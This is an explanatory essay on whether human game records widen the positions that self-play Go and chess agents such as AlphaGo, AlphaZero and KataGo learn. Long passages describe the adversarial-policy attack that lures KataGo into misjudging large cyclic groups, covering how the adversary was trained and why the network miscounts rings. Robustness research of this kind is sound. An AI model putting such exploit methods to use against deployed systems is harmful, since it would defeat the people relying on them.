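# Does Training on Human Games First Widen the Range of Positions a Self-Play Agent Learns?

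## How game-playing agents come to see some positions and not others

In self-play, a game-playing program, or agent, learns from games it plays against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly wider definition that also allows games against past versions of the agent. The method became famous through AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Self-play agents now play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human.

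AlphaGo's developers first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games, then let it improve by playing itself. Later programs learned without human records and became stronger still, but they had odd weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, an agent whose only purpose is to beat one fixed opponent. The opponent was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged. Since KataGo had learned without human games, training on them might have corrected this weakness. Whether it would have depends on which positions an agent encounters in training, and on whether human games include positions that it would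 otherwise miss.

### The rules of Go needed here

Most of the evidence comes from Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them. The empty points directly next to a stone are its liberties, and neighbouring stones of one colour form a chain and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it and takes it off the board.

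A group of stones is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, however well they play. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, which Go players call eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, and cannot legally fill either one first. Two opposing groups can also survive side by side in a standoff called seki, where whoever plays first in the shared space loses stones. A group that cannot escape capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. KataGo misjudged cyclic groups, in which a chain of stones closes into a large ring, usually around enemy stones.

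In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. Each side scores the points its stones occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. KataGo trains under rules that score the board automatically, without the players first agreeing on dead stones. Wang and colleagues explain that it can therefore pass too early and lose a game that two people would have scored as its win.

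### The self-play loop

Game programs have long joined two parts, a design that Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search simulates the looking ahead that players do in their heads, and an evaluation puts a number on how good a position is. In a self-play agent a neural network does the evaluating. Its policy network gives every legal move a probability, and its value network estimates who will win. (The original AlphaGo had two separate networks. Its successors have one network with two outputs, but the names are still useful.)

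*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop that trained AlphaGo Zero, and later agents follow it closely. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random play.

For each move, a tree search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. On every pass down the tree, it follows the moves with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions reached so far through a move. U is a bonus that rises with the policy network's probability for the move and falls with the number of visits to it. The search therefore tries likely moves early and returns most often to those that have led to positions with high values. At the end of each pass, the network evaluates one new position, and the search updates the averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 passes per move,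 which took about 0.4 seconds. The amount of search is usually measured in visits, and the share of visits each move receives is the search's recommendation, which is usually a good deal stronger than the policy network's initial probabilities.

The agent chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. For every position that stood on the board, the program stores the visit shares, q, and the eventual result, z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

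(z − v)² − Σₐ qₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where v is the value network's estimate and pₐ is the policy network's probability for move a. The squared term shrinks as the value estimate approaches the actual result. The sum pulls the policy network towards the search's choices, and the term with c only keeps the weights small. The adjusted network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better games, and so on. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, carried the loop over to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. They updated a single network continually, where AlphaGo Zero had made each new version beat the old one before it could generate games.

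### Which positions reach the training data

A self-play program gets all its positions from its own games. Its search examines many more positions than the game reaches, but the program stores only those that occurred on the board. The Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo and its successors also misses many moves by design, because it works by sampling. Plaat contrasts this with the older approach in chess, which tried every move because a harmless-looking one can set up an attack many moves later.

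A state, s, is a position, and an agent's policy, π, is how it chooses moves. The state distribution d^π(s) is how often π reaches s, measured as the expected number of times s occurs in a game divided by the expected number of positions in a game. It depends partly on where games begin, which Zhang and colleagues write as an initial state distribution ρ. In ordinary Go, every game begins with an empty board. The rest depends on π, because the probability of a line of play is the product of the probabilities of its moves. If a line needs ten moves that the agent would each play one time in twenty, the chance of playing all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, while AlphaGo Zero's longer training run had 29 million games. Many lines can lead to the same kind of position, so that kind of position is far more common than any one line, but it is still less likely to occur if reaching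 it takes a long series of unlikely moves.

Training minimises the error averaged over the distribution d^π. A mistake about a position with d^π(s) near zero adds almost nothing to this average, so training barely corrects it.

The distribution also changes because π changes. At one stage, AlphaGo Zero preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also play, and it later came to prefer a variation that was new to them. Old games do not balance the new ones for long, because AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from its latest 500,000 games. Each iteration added 25,000 games, so a game dropped out after about twenty iterations.

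To counter this, developers add randomness. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero chose each of the first 30 moves with probability proportional to its visits in the search, then always chose the most visited move. Random noise also made up a quarter of the move probabilities at the start of each search, so any move might be tried. But the search, as Silver and colleagues write, "may still overrule bad moves", and which moves count as bad depends largely on the value network. Wu (2020) describes meeting this problem while building KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. The network's initial evaluation could be negative even for a good move tried because of the noise, and the search then dropped the move before more visits could show that it was good. He made the search give such moves a minimum number of visits, √(2PN) for a move with probability P after N visits in total. With P at 2% and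 N at 600, that is about five visits, which may be enough to reveal a tactic that works immediately, but probably not a plan that takes forty moves.

Wu went further by having KataGo branch off into an unusual opening in 5% of games and try an alternative move in 2.5% of positions. One purpose was to make it a better tool for analysing amateur play, which contains mistakes and alternative moves that he said "would not occur in self-play". So the developer of a leading agent assumed that people reach positions that self-play does not. Even with this extra variety, KataGo still misjudged cyclic groups.

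Self-play repairs many weaknesses. If the agent finds a trick that beats it, it begins to play the trick, the training data fill up with examples, and the network learns the answer. Wang and colleagues expect easily discovered exploits to disappear this way. The weaknesses that survive are those the agent seldom finds, and a misjudgement can itself keep the agent from finding them. Suppose the network wrongly rates a large group as safe. The attacking side uses the same network, so its search gives the attack few visits and it plays elsewhere, which means no game result contradicts the rating.

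The value network's training target has the same limitation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) say in the original AlphaGo paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, that they would ideally want the result under perfect play, but in practice they estimate the result when their strongest policy plays both sides. Any error that both sides share therefore affects the target. Agents also train less on positions that look decided. AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it rated as clearly lost, except for a tenth that it played out as a check. KataGo plays on, but it records such positions at a reduced rate, as low as a tenth of the normal one.

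### Coverage and blind spots

An opponent in a real match does not have to play like the agent's policy, π. If the agent follows π and the opponent can make any legal move, the game can reach a certain set of positions. State coverage is the share of that set that appears often enough in training for the agent to learn it. Self-play samples only the positions that arise when the opponent also follows π, with some noise.

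No agent could train on every possible position. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of about 10¹⁷² possible states for Go, and 29 million games of some 150 moves each contain fewer than five billion. Almost every position in the middle of a serious game is therefore new to the agent, which relies on what its network learned from similar positions. Coverage is better judged by kinds of position, but there is no agreed way to divide positions into kinds. That makes coverage hard to measure, and most of the evidence is indirect, from people finding positions where the agent fails and then investigating why.

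A blind spot is a kind of position that an otherwise strong agent systematically misjudges. Poor coverage in the training data is one possible cause, but the network may also be unable to represent what matters in the position. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the project's list of specially trained networks, includes a small one with only six blocks of layers, too few to take in the whole board at once. According to the page, this network may be even weaker than usual with very large groups and capturing races, where Go networks are already weak. More training games, human or otherwise, would not remove the limit set by its few layers. A blind spot therefore does not prove that training data is missing, and human games can help only when it is.

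### Three uses of human games

Human games can supply an agent's initial weights through supervised pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the moves in human records. Self-play then starts from those weights. The result is a human-started agent, such as the original AlphaGo. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, is a useful case because it shared AlphaGo Zero's architecture and learning algorithm but began from human data. The comparison is imperfect because Master also used some handcrafted features. Pretraining affects coverage indirectly, by changing π and therefore which positions the early self-play games reach. The human games themselves do not enter the self-play data. As self-play changes π further, a benefit can last only if the weights retain what they learned from human games, or if the human start has permanently changed the course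 of self-play. The weights may not retain it. KataGo's developers spent a few months tuning one network exclusively on 9-by-9 boards, and they warn that it will have forgotten how to evaluate other board sizes accurately.

A developer can instead keep using the human data throughout training. One way is to mix human positions into every round, so that the network keeps learning from them directly. Another is to add a penalty that grows as the agent's move probabilities drift away from those of a human-imitation model, a network trained only to predict human moves. The penalty keeps some probability on human moves in the agent's policy π, so self-play continues to reach the positions those moves lead to. This may weaken the agent's play where the human moves are poor. It also does little for positions that human players avoid, since an accurate model of human play gives low probability to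 the moves that lead there.

Seeded starts change ρ. A self-play game begins from a chosen position, perhaps one from a human record, so reaching that position doesn't depend on the agent choosing a series of unlikely moves. But the agent plays both sides after that, so the new coverage includes only the positions that π reaches from the seed. If neither side can find the move that refutes a bad position, the agent will learn the wrong value from the game's result. Seeds can also come from sources other than human games. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, 0.08% at first, have started from positions in which the cyclic attack is already under way.

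People who discuss "training on human games" often don't distinguish using the games to set an agent's initial weights from using them to supply starting positions for self-play. Evidence about one use may be of very little help in judging the other. If an agent whose initial weights came from human games has a blind spot, that is evidence against such weights as a cure, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the same games had supplied starting positions.

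### The agents

The agents that matter most here differ in what they learned from:

| Agent | Game | Human games in training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | Initial weights, from 30 million positions on the KGS Go server | Yes, after pretraining |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | None | Yes, from random weights |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | None | Yes, from random weights |
| Leela Zero | Go | None | Yes, plus data from ELF OpenGo, another self-play program |
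| KataGo | Go | None at the start | Yes, from random weights; some seeded starts since December 2022 |
| Maia | Chess | All of its training data, from the website Lichess | None |
| KataGo's human network | Go | All of its training data, across ranks and periods | None |

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started from random weights and learned only from self-play, without human games. KataGo is a long series of networks, so a result about it means little without the date of the network tested. Wu started KataGo from random play with no outside data, and its networks up to late 2022 are a fair test of what self-play does without human games. Later networks have had seeded starts, and work on particular blind spots was still going on in 2025.

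The two human-imitation models are built to predict human moves and are not especially strong players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a customised version of AlphaZero that predicts the moves of players at a chosen skill level. Maia does this without tree search, according to *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025). KataGo's human network, released in July 2024, does a similar job for Go and is separate from the main training run. Such models give some idea of how far human play differs from an engine's. The Maia work found that existing engines, including an open-source version of AlphaZero, do not predict human moves well. However, *Maia-2* (2024), which replaced Maia's separate networks for each skill level with a single one, reports a gap in accuracy of only 6 percentage points between the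 original Maia and the chess engine Leela. That difference is modest on a single move, but over a whole game it could still lead to quite different positions. An accuracy figure cannot show whether those include the positions that agents misjudge.

### Three views

One view is that human games add positions, because people make mistakes and try plans that a strong agent soon stops playing. Another is that human games have the same gaps as self-play, because players who see a disaster coming avoid it, so it never appears in the record. A third is that the contents of the records hardly matter, because later self-play overwrites whatever the network learned from them. The disagreement is largely factual and depends on how often the positions behind known blind spots occur in human games, whether a network that has seen them learns to judge them correctly, and how much of that learning remains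 after millions of games of self-play.

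## The case that human games add positions self-play neglects

The view that human games widen an agent's coverage rests on the variety of those games. A self-play agent uses one policy at a time to choose the moves for both sides, while a collection of human games comes from many people, who had different teachers, follow different fashions and vary widely in strength. Some have spent years on openings that most experts consider dubious. Others blunder, and their opponents have to work out how to take advantage.

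### Why many players reach positions that one agent does not

Differences between players add more to the range of positions than random variation between moves does. A self-play agent reaches the ten-move line described earlier about once in ten trillion games. Suppose that one human game in a thousand features a player who likes this line and plays each of its moves nine times out of ten. The chance of the whole line is then 0.001 × 0.9¹⁰, or about one in 2,900, and an archive of 160,000 games would contain it more than fifty times. These figures are illustrative and assume that opponents allow the line, but a player with a plan keeps to it for many moves in a row, and random variation seldom produces such a sequence.

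A network trained to predict human moves can learn such a plan too, if the archive has enough examples. After the first few moves, the position shows that the plan is under way, so the network should give the continuation a high probability, even though very few games begin that way.

A self-play agent can also get stuck with its own wrong judgment that a line is bad. Zhang and colleagues list convergence to inferior strategies among the limitations of self-play. Human players disagree about which lines are bad, so when most experts wrongly dismiss an opening, a few players usually keep playing it, and the record shows their results. Human players also keep making crude mistakes, which supply new examples of how to punish them. A strong agent seldom makes such mistakes against itself, and because it trains on recent games, it eventually has few of these examples left.

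The large number of self-play games doesn't make up for their narrowness if the agent almost never plays some of the lines that people play. Illescas (2018), a chess grandmaster who was part of the Deep Blue team, notes that AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, while a large database of human chess held barely seven million, about 200,000 of them between masters. If the agent plays a line a million times less often than people do, playing six times as many games still leaves it with far fewer examples of that line than the database has.

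### How AlphaGo learned from human games

The original AlphaGo used this variety. Silver and colleagues trained its first policy network on games from KGS, an online Go server. The dataset contained 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the server's top grades. In 35.4% of the games, the weaker player had a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start. Those games matter for coverage because White, the stronger player, begins well behind and has to complicate the game, a situation that self-play never begins with if it always starts from an empty board.

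The selection also left out everyone below 6 dan, so it contains only good players' mistakes. The developers removed all the passes too, so the network could not learn from these games when it is safe to pass, which is one of the things KataGo later got wrong.

For each position, training raised the probability of the move that the human player had chosen. The developers kept back the first million positions as a test. On these, the network's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, or 55.7% if its only input was the board and the recent moves. The best result from any other group was 44.4%. (The most accurate network was too slow for match play, and the match version managed 55.4%.)

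At 57% accuracy, the player chose a move other than the network's first choice in more than four positions out of ten. Some of these mismatches are due to the network's failings, but good players also disagree with one another, and training by imitation preserves their disagreement. If half the players choose one move in a certain kind of position and half choose another, the network predicts best by giving each move a probability of about a half.

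Self-play came next. The developers copied the weights into a second policy network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. They picked each opponent at random from a pool, so that the network would not adapt too closely to its current self. Neither side used tree search. After each game they changed the weights, ρ, in proportion to

zₜ · ∂ log p_ρ(aₜ | sₜ) / ∂ρ

where aₜ is the move played in position sₜ, and zₜ is again the result, +1 or −1, for the player who made it. Each of the winner's moves therefore became more likely and each of the loser's less likely, whether or not the move itself was good. Over many games the good moves come out ahead, because they appear more often on the winning side.

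This stage lasted one day and used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, far fewer than AlphaGo Zero's 29 million. Even so, the self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained policy it started from. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, although Pachi used search and the network did not.

### The weaker policy was the better guide

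In a match, AlphaGo's tree search used a policy network to suggest moves. AlphaGo played better with the human-trained policy than with the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy was clearly the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas self-play training optimizes for the single best one.

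This explanation fits the way the two networks learned. Suppose a position offers two moves, one of which wins 52% of games and the other 50%. If people play them equally often, a network that imitates people will play each about half the time. A network trained to win does slightly better each time it shifts probability from the second move to the first, and nothing in the update rule stops the shift, so it ends up playing the first move almost always. That is fine if the percentages are right. But the second move may only look worse because the network hasn't yet learned how to follow it up, in which case the network stops playing the move before it has learned to play the positions that come after it.

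The search makes the loss worse because its bonus for trying a move depends on the probability the policy network assigns to that move. The search therefore rarely tries moves whose probability is close to zero.

So self-play probably narrowed AlphaGo's policy, and using the narrower policy in the search made AlphaGo somewhat weaker. The finding is weaker as evidence about coverage. Silver and colleagues don't report the size of the difference or how widely each network spread its probabilities. The comparison also concerns search during a match, after training has ended. DeepMind soon replaced this kind of self-play with the AlphaGo Zero loop, in which the policy network learns from visit shares and can keep several moves at a substantial probability.

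Human games also influenced the search in another way. The developers used eight million positions from another server, Tygem, to train a small policy that predicted 24.2% of human moves but could choose a move in two microseconds. Whenever the search reached a new position, AlphaGo used this policy to play the game out to the end, and it gave the result the same weight as the value network's estimate. This combination won at least 95% of its games against versions that used the value network or the playouts alone. The original AlphaGo thus had a check on its value network that did not come from self-play. AlphaGo Zero's search relies on the network's evaluation alone, so it has less to offset the network's misjudgements.

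### How AlphaGo's value network got its positions

The developers first tried training the value network to predict the winner from each position in the human games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions. A gap that size is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network had memorised the outcomes of particular games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so a network that can identify the game can predict the result for all its positions, about 180 on average. The 29.4 million positions contained only 160,000 separate results.

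What the human games lacked here was separate results, not necessarily variety. The developers got round the shortage by having their networks produce more than 30 million new games, each in the following way:

1. The program picks a number U at random between 1 and 450, and the human-trained policy plays both sides for the first U − 1 moves.
2. The program plays move U at random from all the legal moves.
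3. The self-play policy plays both sides to the end of the game.
4. The program stores a single position, the one just after the random move, together with the final result.

With this data the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on test positions, so the gap shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. The two test errors, 0.37 and 0.234, come from different sets of positions, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Later agents have faced the same problem. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, describes a version of AlphaZero that took at most 30 positions from a game on average, because neighbouring positions are so alike.

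Silver and colleagues say they made the choices in the first two steps noisier to make the data more diverse. If their explanation of the search result is right, the human-trained policy spreads its choices over more moves than the self-play policy, so the games branch out in more directions. The random move then leads to a position that neither policy would normally reach. Most legal moves in Go are poor, so the stored position often comes straight after a blunder, and the rest of the game shows how the blunder affects the result. The self-play policy takes over at that point, so the result reflects stronger play. If the human-trained policy had finished the games, its mistakes would have influenced the value network's predictions. Silver and colleagues found that a value network trained on results from the self-play policy worked better in AlphaGo than one trained on results from the human-trained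 policy.

But the recipe adds only one random move to humanlike play. A large cyclic group takes many moves to build, so the recipe is unlikely to produce one unless the human-trained policy was already heading that way. The self-play policy also finished the games without search, and if it misjudged a strange position for both sides, the stored result could be wrong. Silver and colleagues do not compare the recipe with a version that leaves out the human-trained policy or the random move, so it is unknown how much either contributed. AlphaGo still lost a game to Lee Sedol, so its training had not removed every weakness.

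AlphaGo doesn't isolate the effect of supervised pretraining, because it used human games in three ways. They supplied the initial weights for its self-play policy. The human-trained policy also provided something close to seeded starts for the games that trained the value network, and it guided search during matches. If AlphaGo covered more positions than a self-play-only agent, the initial weights may have contributed little to the difference.

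### AlphaZero found the common chess openings by itself

In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero, which trained without human games, discovered all twelve of the most popular human chess openings and played them frequently during training. Each of these openings appears more than 100,000 times in an online database. This is evidence against the claim that self-play neglects much of what people play, since an agent that did so would be expected to miss some well-known openings. DeepMind (2018), in its own account of the project, adds that AlphaZero also independently developed other common features of human chess, such as attention to king safety and pawn structure.

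AlphaZero could also play these openings well. It played 100 games from each against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, and won more games than it lost from every opening. Over the 1,200 games it had 290 wins, 886 draws and 24 losses. Illescas points out that Stockfish played without its opening book, the stored library of opening moves it normally uses, and made elementary strategic errors as a result.

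This is a serious objection to the idea that agents need human games to reach the positions people reach, but popular openings are an easy test. They are popular largely because good players have found them sound, and an agent that looks for sound moves will tend to find the same ones. They are also short. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so even random play produces any given opening's first move for each side about once in 400 games, and AlphaZero's earliest games were close to random. The version that McGrath and colleagues studied also stopped sampling its moves after the first thirty, as AlphaGo Zero had done, so much of the deliberate variety is in the opening. The twelve openings don't show how well AlphaZero covered openings that experts reject, or positions that arise only after forty moves of odd play.

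### The openings AlphaZero took up and dropped

The AlphaZero paper also has graphs of how often each opening appeared during training, which Illescas reads hour by hour. After about two hours, AlphaZero often played the French Defence, in which Black answers the two-square advance of White's king's pawn by moving the opposite pawn one square. It then switched to the Caro-Kann, where Black begins with a different pawn, and at about the sixth hour to the Ruy Lopez, where Black copies White's first move. It never played much of the Sicilian Defence, although Sicilian lines make up three of the twelve popular openings. It also gradually stopped opening with the king's pawn in favour of the Queen's Gambit and the English Opening. The table lists these changes beside the results against Stockfish, combining the games with White and with Black.

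| Opening | When AlphaZero played it in training | Wins, draws and losses against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| French Defence | Often at about two hours, then dropped | 43, 57, 0 |
| Caro-Kann Defence | From the second to the sixth hour | 29, 70, 1 |
| Ruy Lopez | From the sixth hour | 33, 66, 1 |
| Queen's Gambit | Increasingly throughout | 17, 81, 2 |
| English Opening | Noticeably from the fifth hour | 28, 70, 2 |
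| Sicilian Defence (three lines, 300 games) | Little, mainly in the sixth hour | 55, 231, 14 |

Illescas warns that these opening frequencies depend on the choices of both sides. If White opens with the queen's pawn, Black cannot play a Sicilian. The decline of the French and the Caro-Kann may therefore reflect White's first move as much as any judgement about Black's reply. This matters for coverage because one change of preference at the start of the game can make several families of positions rarer at once. Those positions also leave the training data quickly, because the AlphaZero that McGrath and colleagues studied trained on only the latest million positions.

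AlphaZero doesn't seem to have forgotten the French, however. Its best results against Stockfish came in that opening, even though it had switched to others hours earlier in training. Illescas suspects that the early practice made it an expert, but he also considers that the French may be a bad opening, or that Stockfish plays it badly without its book. 39 of AlphaZero's 43 wins there came as White, so it mostly showed that it could beat the French. Still, the results count against the assumption that an agent forgets positions when it stops visiting them.

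The Sicilian results fit the worry about coverage better. The three Sicilian lines made up a quarter of the games but accounted for 14 of AlphaZero's 24 losses. One would expect this if AlphaZero had learned less about an opening it seldom played. But nine of those losses came in a single line, and human grandmasters also draw slightly less often in the Sicilian than in most other openings, so this is weak evidence at best.

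An article by ChessBase, a chess software company, has clearer evidence that self-play can neglect a line for no good reason. It compares four separate training runs of AlphaZero, all in the same position of the Ruy Lopez, where Black can attack White's bishop with a pawn or bring out a second knight. ChessBase describes the two replies as equally good, but each run settled on one of them:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
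|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn move (3…a6) | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Knight move (3…Nf6) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

The percentages are the policy network's probabilities after a million training steps. If the moves are equally good, each run concentrated on one of them more or less by chance. Neglecting a single move does little harm, since 5% of a large number of games is still a large number. But a line that takes the 5% branch five times has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million, and would appear about 14 times in 44 million games.

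Human players seem to have widened their range of openings over time, whereas AlphaZero began by trying everything and then discarded most of it. In the same article, Kapishnikov says that everyone seemed to open with the king's pawn in the 1500s and that other first moves became respectable over the following centuries. The comparison somewhat favors humans, because few games survive from the 1500s and they may not be typical. But old human games stay in the archive when fashions change, so a developer who trains on them gets the discarded lines along with the current ones.

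Sceptics can reply that AlphaZero discarded most moves because they were worse, which is part of learning to play well. The four runs also suggest that training several agents and having them play one another could add variety without any human games. That would probably cover both replies in the Ruy Lopez. It might help much less with a misjudgement that all the agents share because they learned by the same method. Human games have more to offer there, provided that some players have never accepted the agents' judgement and their games reach the positions in question.

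## The case that human games have the same gaps

Human players differ in style and strength, but almost all of them are trying to win, so they avoid moves that look bad or pointless. A self-play agent does the same. Positions that arise only when one player spends a hundred moves on a plan that ought to fail, and the other does nothing to stop it, will be rare in both kinds of games. A user of the Online Go forum makes this argument about KataGo's trouble with cyclic groups in the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, writing that such positions are absent from human games because no decent player would let an opponent build one. On this view, human games add dubious openings and ordinary blunders, but not the positions that only a very strange opponent would aim for.

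### How the cyclic attack works

Small rings are common in Go, since the stones around a single eye form one, and KataGo handles them well. It makes mistakes with large rings that have enemy stones inside and are not otherwise safe. The opponent can capture such a ring like any other chain, by filling all its liberties, both inside and outside the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player on the research team, goes through a typical game in *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. The adversary opened so badly that by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary started a small square group that was dead by normal standards. From move 74, over more than a hundred moves, it used these stones to lead KataGo into forming an isolated ring and to surround that ring. Until move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin,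 but it played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points.

Wang and colleagues found this attack without looking for it. They trained the adversary with much the same loop that trains KataGo, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. They also changed its search, which chose the adversary's moves in the usual way but drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network. The search therefore selected moves that work against KataGo, whether or not they would work against a good reply.

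The adversary's network started from random weights and was far smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40. Since it would have lost every game to the full KataGo, Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weak version and moved to a stronger one whenever it was winning more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest version, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move. At first the adversary attacked large groups with few liberties, most of them not rings, but this failed against even a moderate amount of search. It settled on attacking rings only later. The whole run took about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, and 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

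The finished adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits and 72% of 50 when it had ten million, though with so few games these two figures could easily be off by ten points. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

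The same adversary is a poor Go player. One of its creators, a novice, beat it playing both Black and White. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and analysed games with it. Wu had already noticed that networks of this kind misjudge rings in test positions, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used the weakness to win before their adversary did. This is decent evidence for the argument, because these players had three years to find the attack and apparently never came close to it.

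Human games also tend to end before such a trap could work. The adversary's plan leaves it hopelessly behind until it makes the capture. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, lists two sample games in which the plan failed against KataGo at ten million visits, and the adversary lost by 127.5 and 282.5 points. According to Asia Business Daily's *Is Counting Rare in Professional Go?*, professional games rarely reach the point-counting stage, which the article links to players' readiness to accept defeat. A professional who started building the trap would probably resign before finishing it.

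### How often large rings occur

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the research for a wider audience, says only that such positions rarely occur in human games. In a comment on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu says that large rings that are not already strong or alive for other reasons probably occur in less than 0.1% of games. He says that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and is usually news among Go commentators.

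This is an estimate from experience, and Wu does not give separate figures for human games and self-play. His remark about professionals suggests a much lower rate. Assuming professionals play a plausible 3,000 recorded games a year, one case every three years is about 0.01% of games. But he was talking about notable cases, and there may have been others that nobody commented on.

*Joe's Go Database*, a public collection of games by professionals and top amateurs, has 515,749 games in its training set. At a rate of 0.1%, at most about 516 of them would contain a large vulnerable ring. At 0.01%, about 52 would. AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games, and at the 0.1% rate at most 160 of those would contain one.

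Those games would be spread over many kinds of position. The ring may have no eye, a small eye or a large one. The group inside it may be dead, alive or unsettled. The ring may or may not be in a race with a group outside, and its liberties may lie mostly inside or mostly outside. Those four features alone give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, or about 14 games for each if the 516 games were spread evenly. One game supplies dozens of positions with the ring on the board, but they are nearly identical and share one result. AlphaGo's value network had the same problem.

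How much the human games add also depends on how often self-play produces the same positions. KataGo's 57 million games would provide as many examples as the whole human collection, 516, if one game in 110,000 contained such a ring. Nobody has published the actual rate. If it is lower, the human games would more than double the number of examples, though 516 is still a small number to add.

A share of 0.1% may be enough to affect what a network learns. Seeded starts from cyclic positions were at first no more common than that in KataGo's training, and Wu reports that they changed the network's evaluations of many such positions within two months. He infers that cyclic positions had been far rarer in ordinary self-play. But KataGo keeps playing new games from its seeds, while training on a human archive repeats the same few hundred games.

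### How a network can miscount a ring

Having few examples would matter less if the network had learned a method of judging groups that also works for rings. Wu thinks it learned a method that works for almost all groups except rings. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer updates every point on the board from that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves across the board one step per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

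A natural way to count the liberties of a chain under this restriction is to pass running totals from stone to stone. Suppose a stone's eastern neighbour reports three liberties from its side and the stone has one more of its own. The stone then reports four to its western neighbour. In symbols, if ℓ(s) is the number of liberties next to stone s, its report to a neighbouring stone t in the same chain is

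m(s→t) = ℓ(s) + Σᵤ m(u→s)

where u runs over the stones next to s in the chain, apart from t. Leaving out t keeps a total from going straight back to where it came from. Any stone can get the count for the whole chain by adding its own liberties to the reports from all its neighbours, with some correction for empty points that touch the chain from more than one side.

This works on a chain that branches like a tree, because every branch has an end where the reports start, but a ring has no end. In a ring of 20 stones with six liberties, a total travelling clockwise reaches six after 20 steps, when it has gone all the way round. Nothing in the total records where it started, so it keeps growing and reaches 12 after 40 steps. Totals going the other way grow in the same way. A group about to be captured can therefore look as if it has liberties to spare, and eyes may be overcounted for the same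 reason.

The correct count is the number of different empty points next to the chain. To compute it around a ring, the network would have to keep track of which points it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity. Small rings are easier because a few layers can take in the whole shape and the training data are full of them. Training provides little pressure to improve on large ones. Posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says the simple method works in over 99.9% of natural games. Even in the exceptions, the ring often survives, so the result of the game agrees with the wrong count. This happens because some eyes in a large ring that would normally be false, meaning that the opponent could force the owner to fill them, become real when the stones around them are also connected the long way round.

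The blogger doubted that this was the full explanation, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those groups contain no large ring. When he edited a position to break the ring, KataGo's misjudgement usually disappeared, even if the enemy group inside was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game. This broke the ring without changing the best move or the fate of any group, and it shifted the score by at most a point, but the evaluation changed dramatically in many versions of KataGo.

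These tests are strong evidence that the ring causes the error, but they don't show that the network is literally counting in circles. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right. Convolution can't be the root cause, because *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack also beats a Go program built on a transformer, a different kind of network. The shortage of examples is still a plausible cause in both kinds of network.

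### People handle rings they have seldom seen

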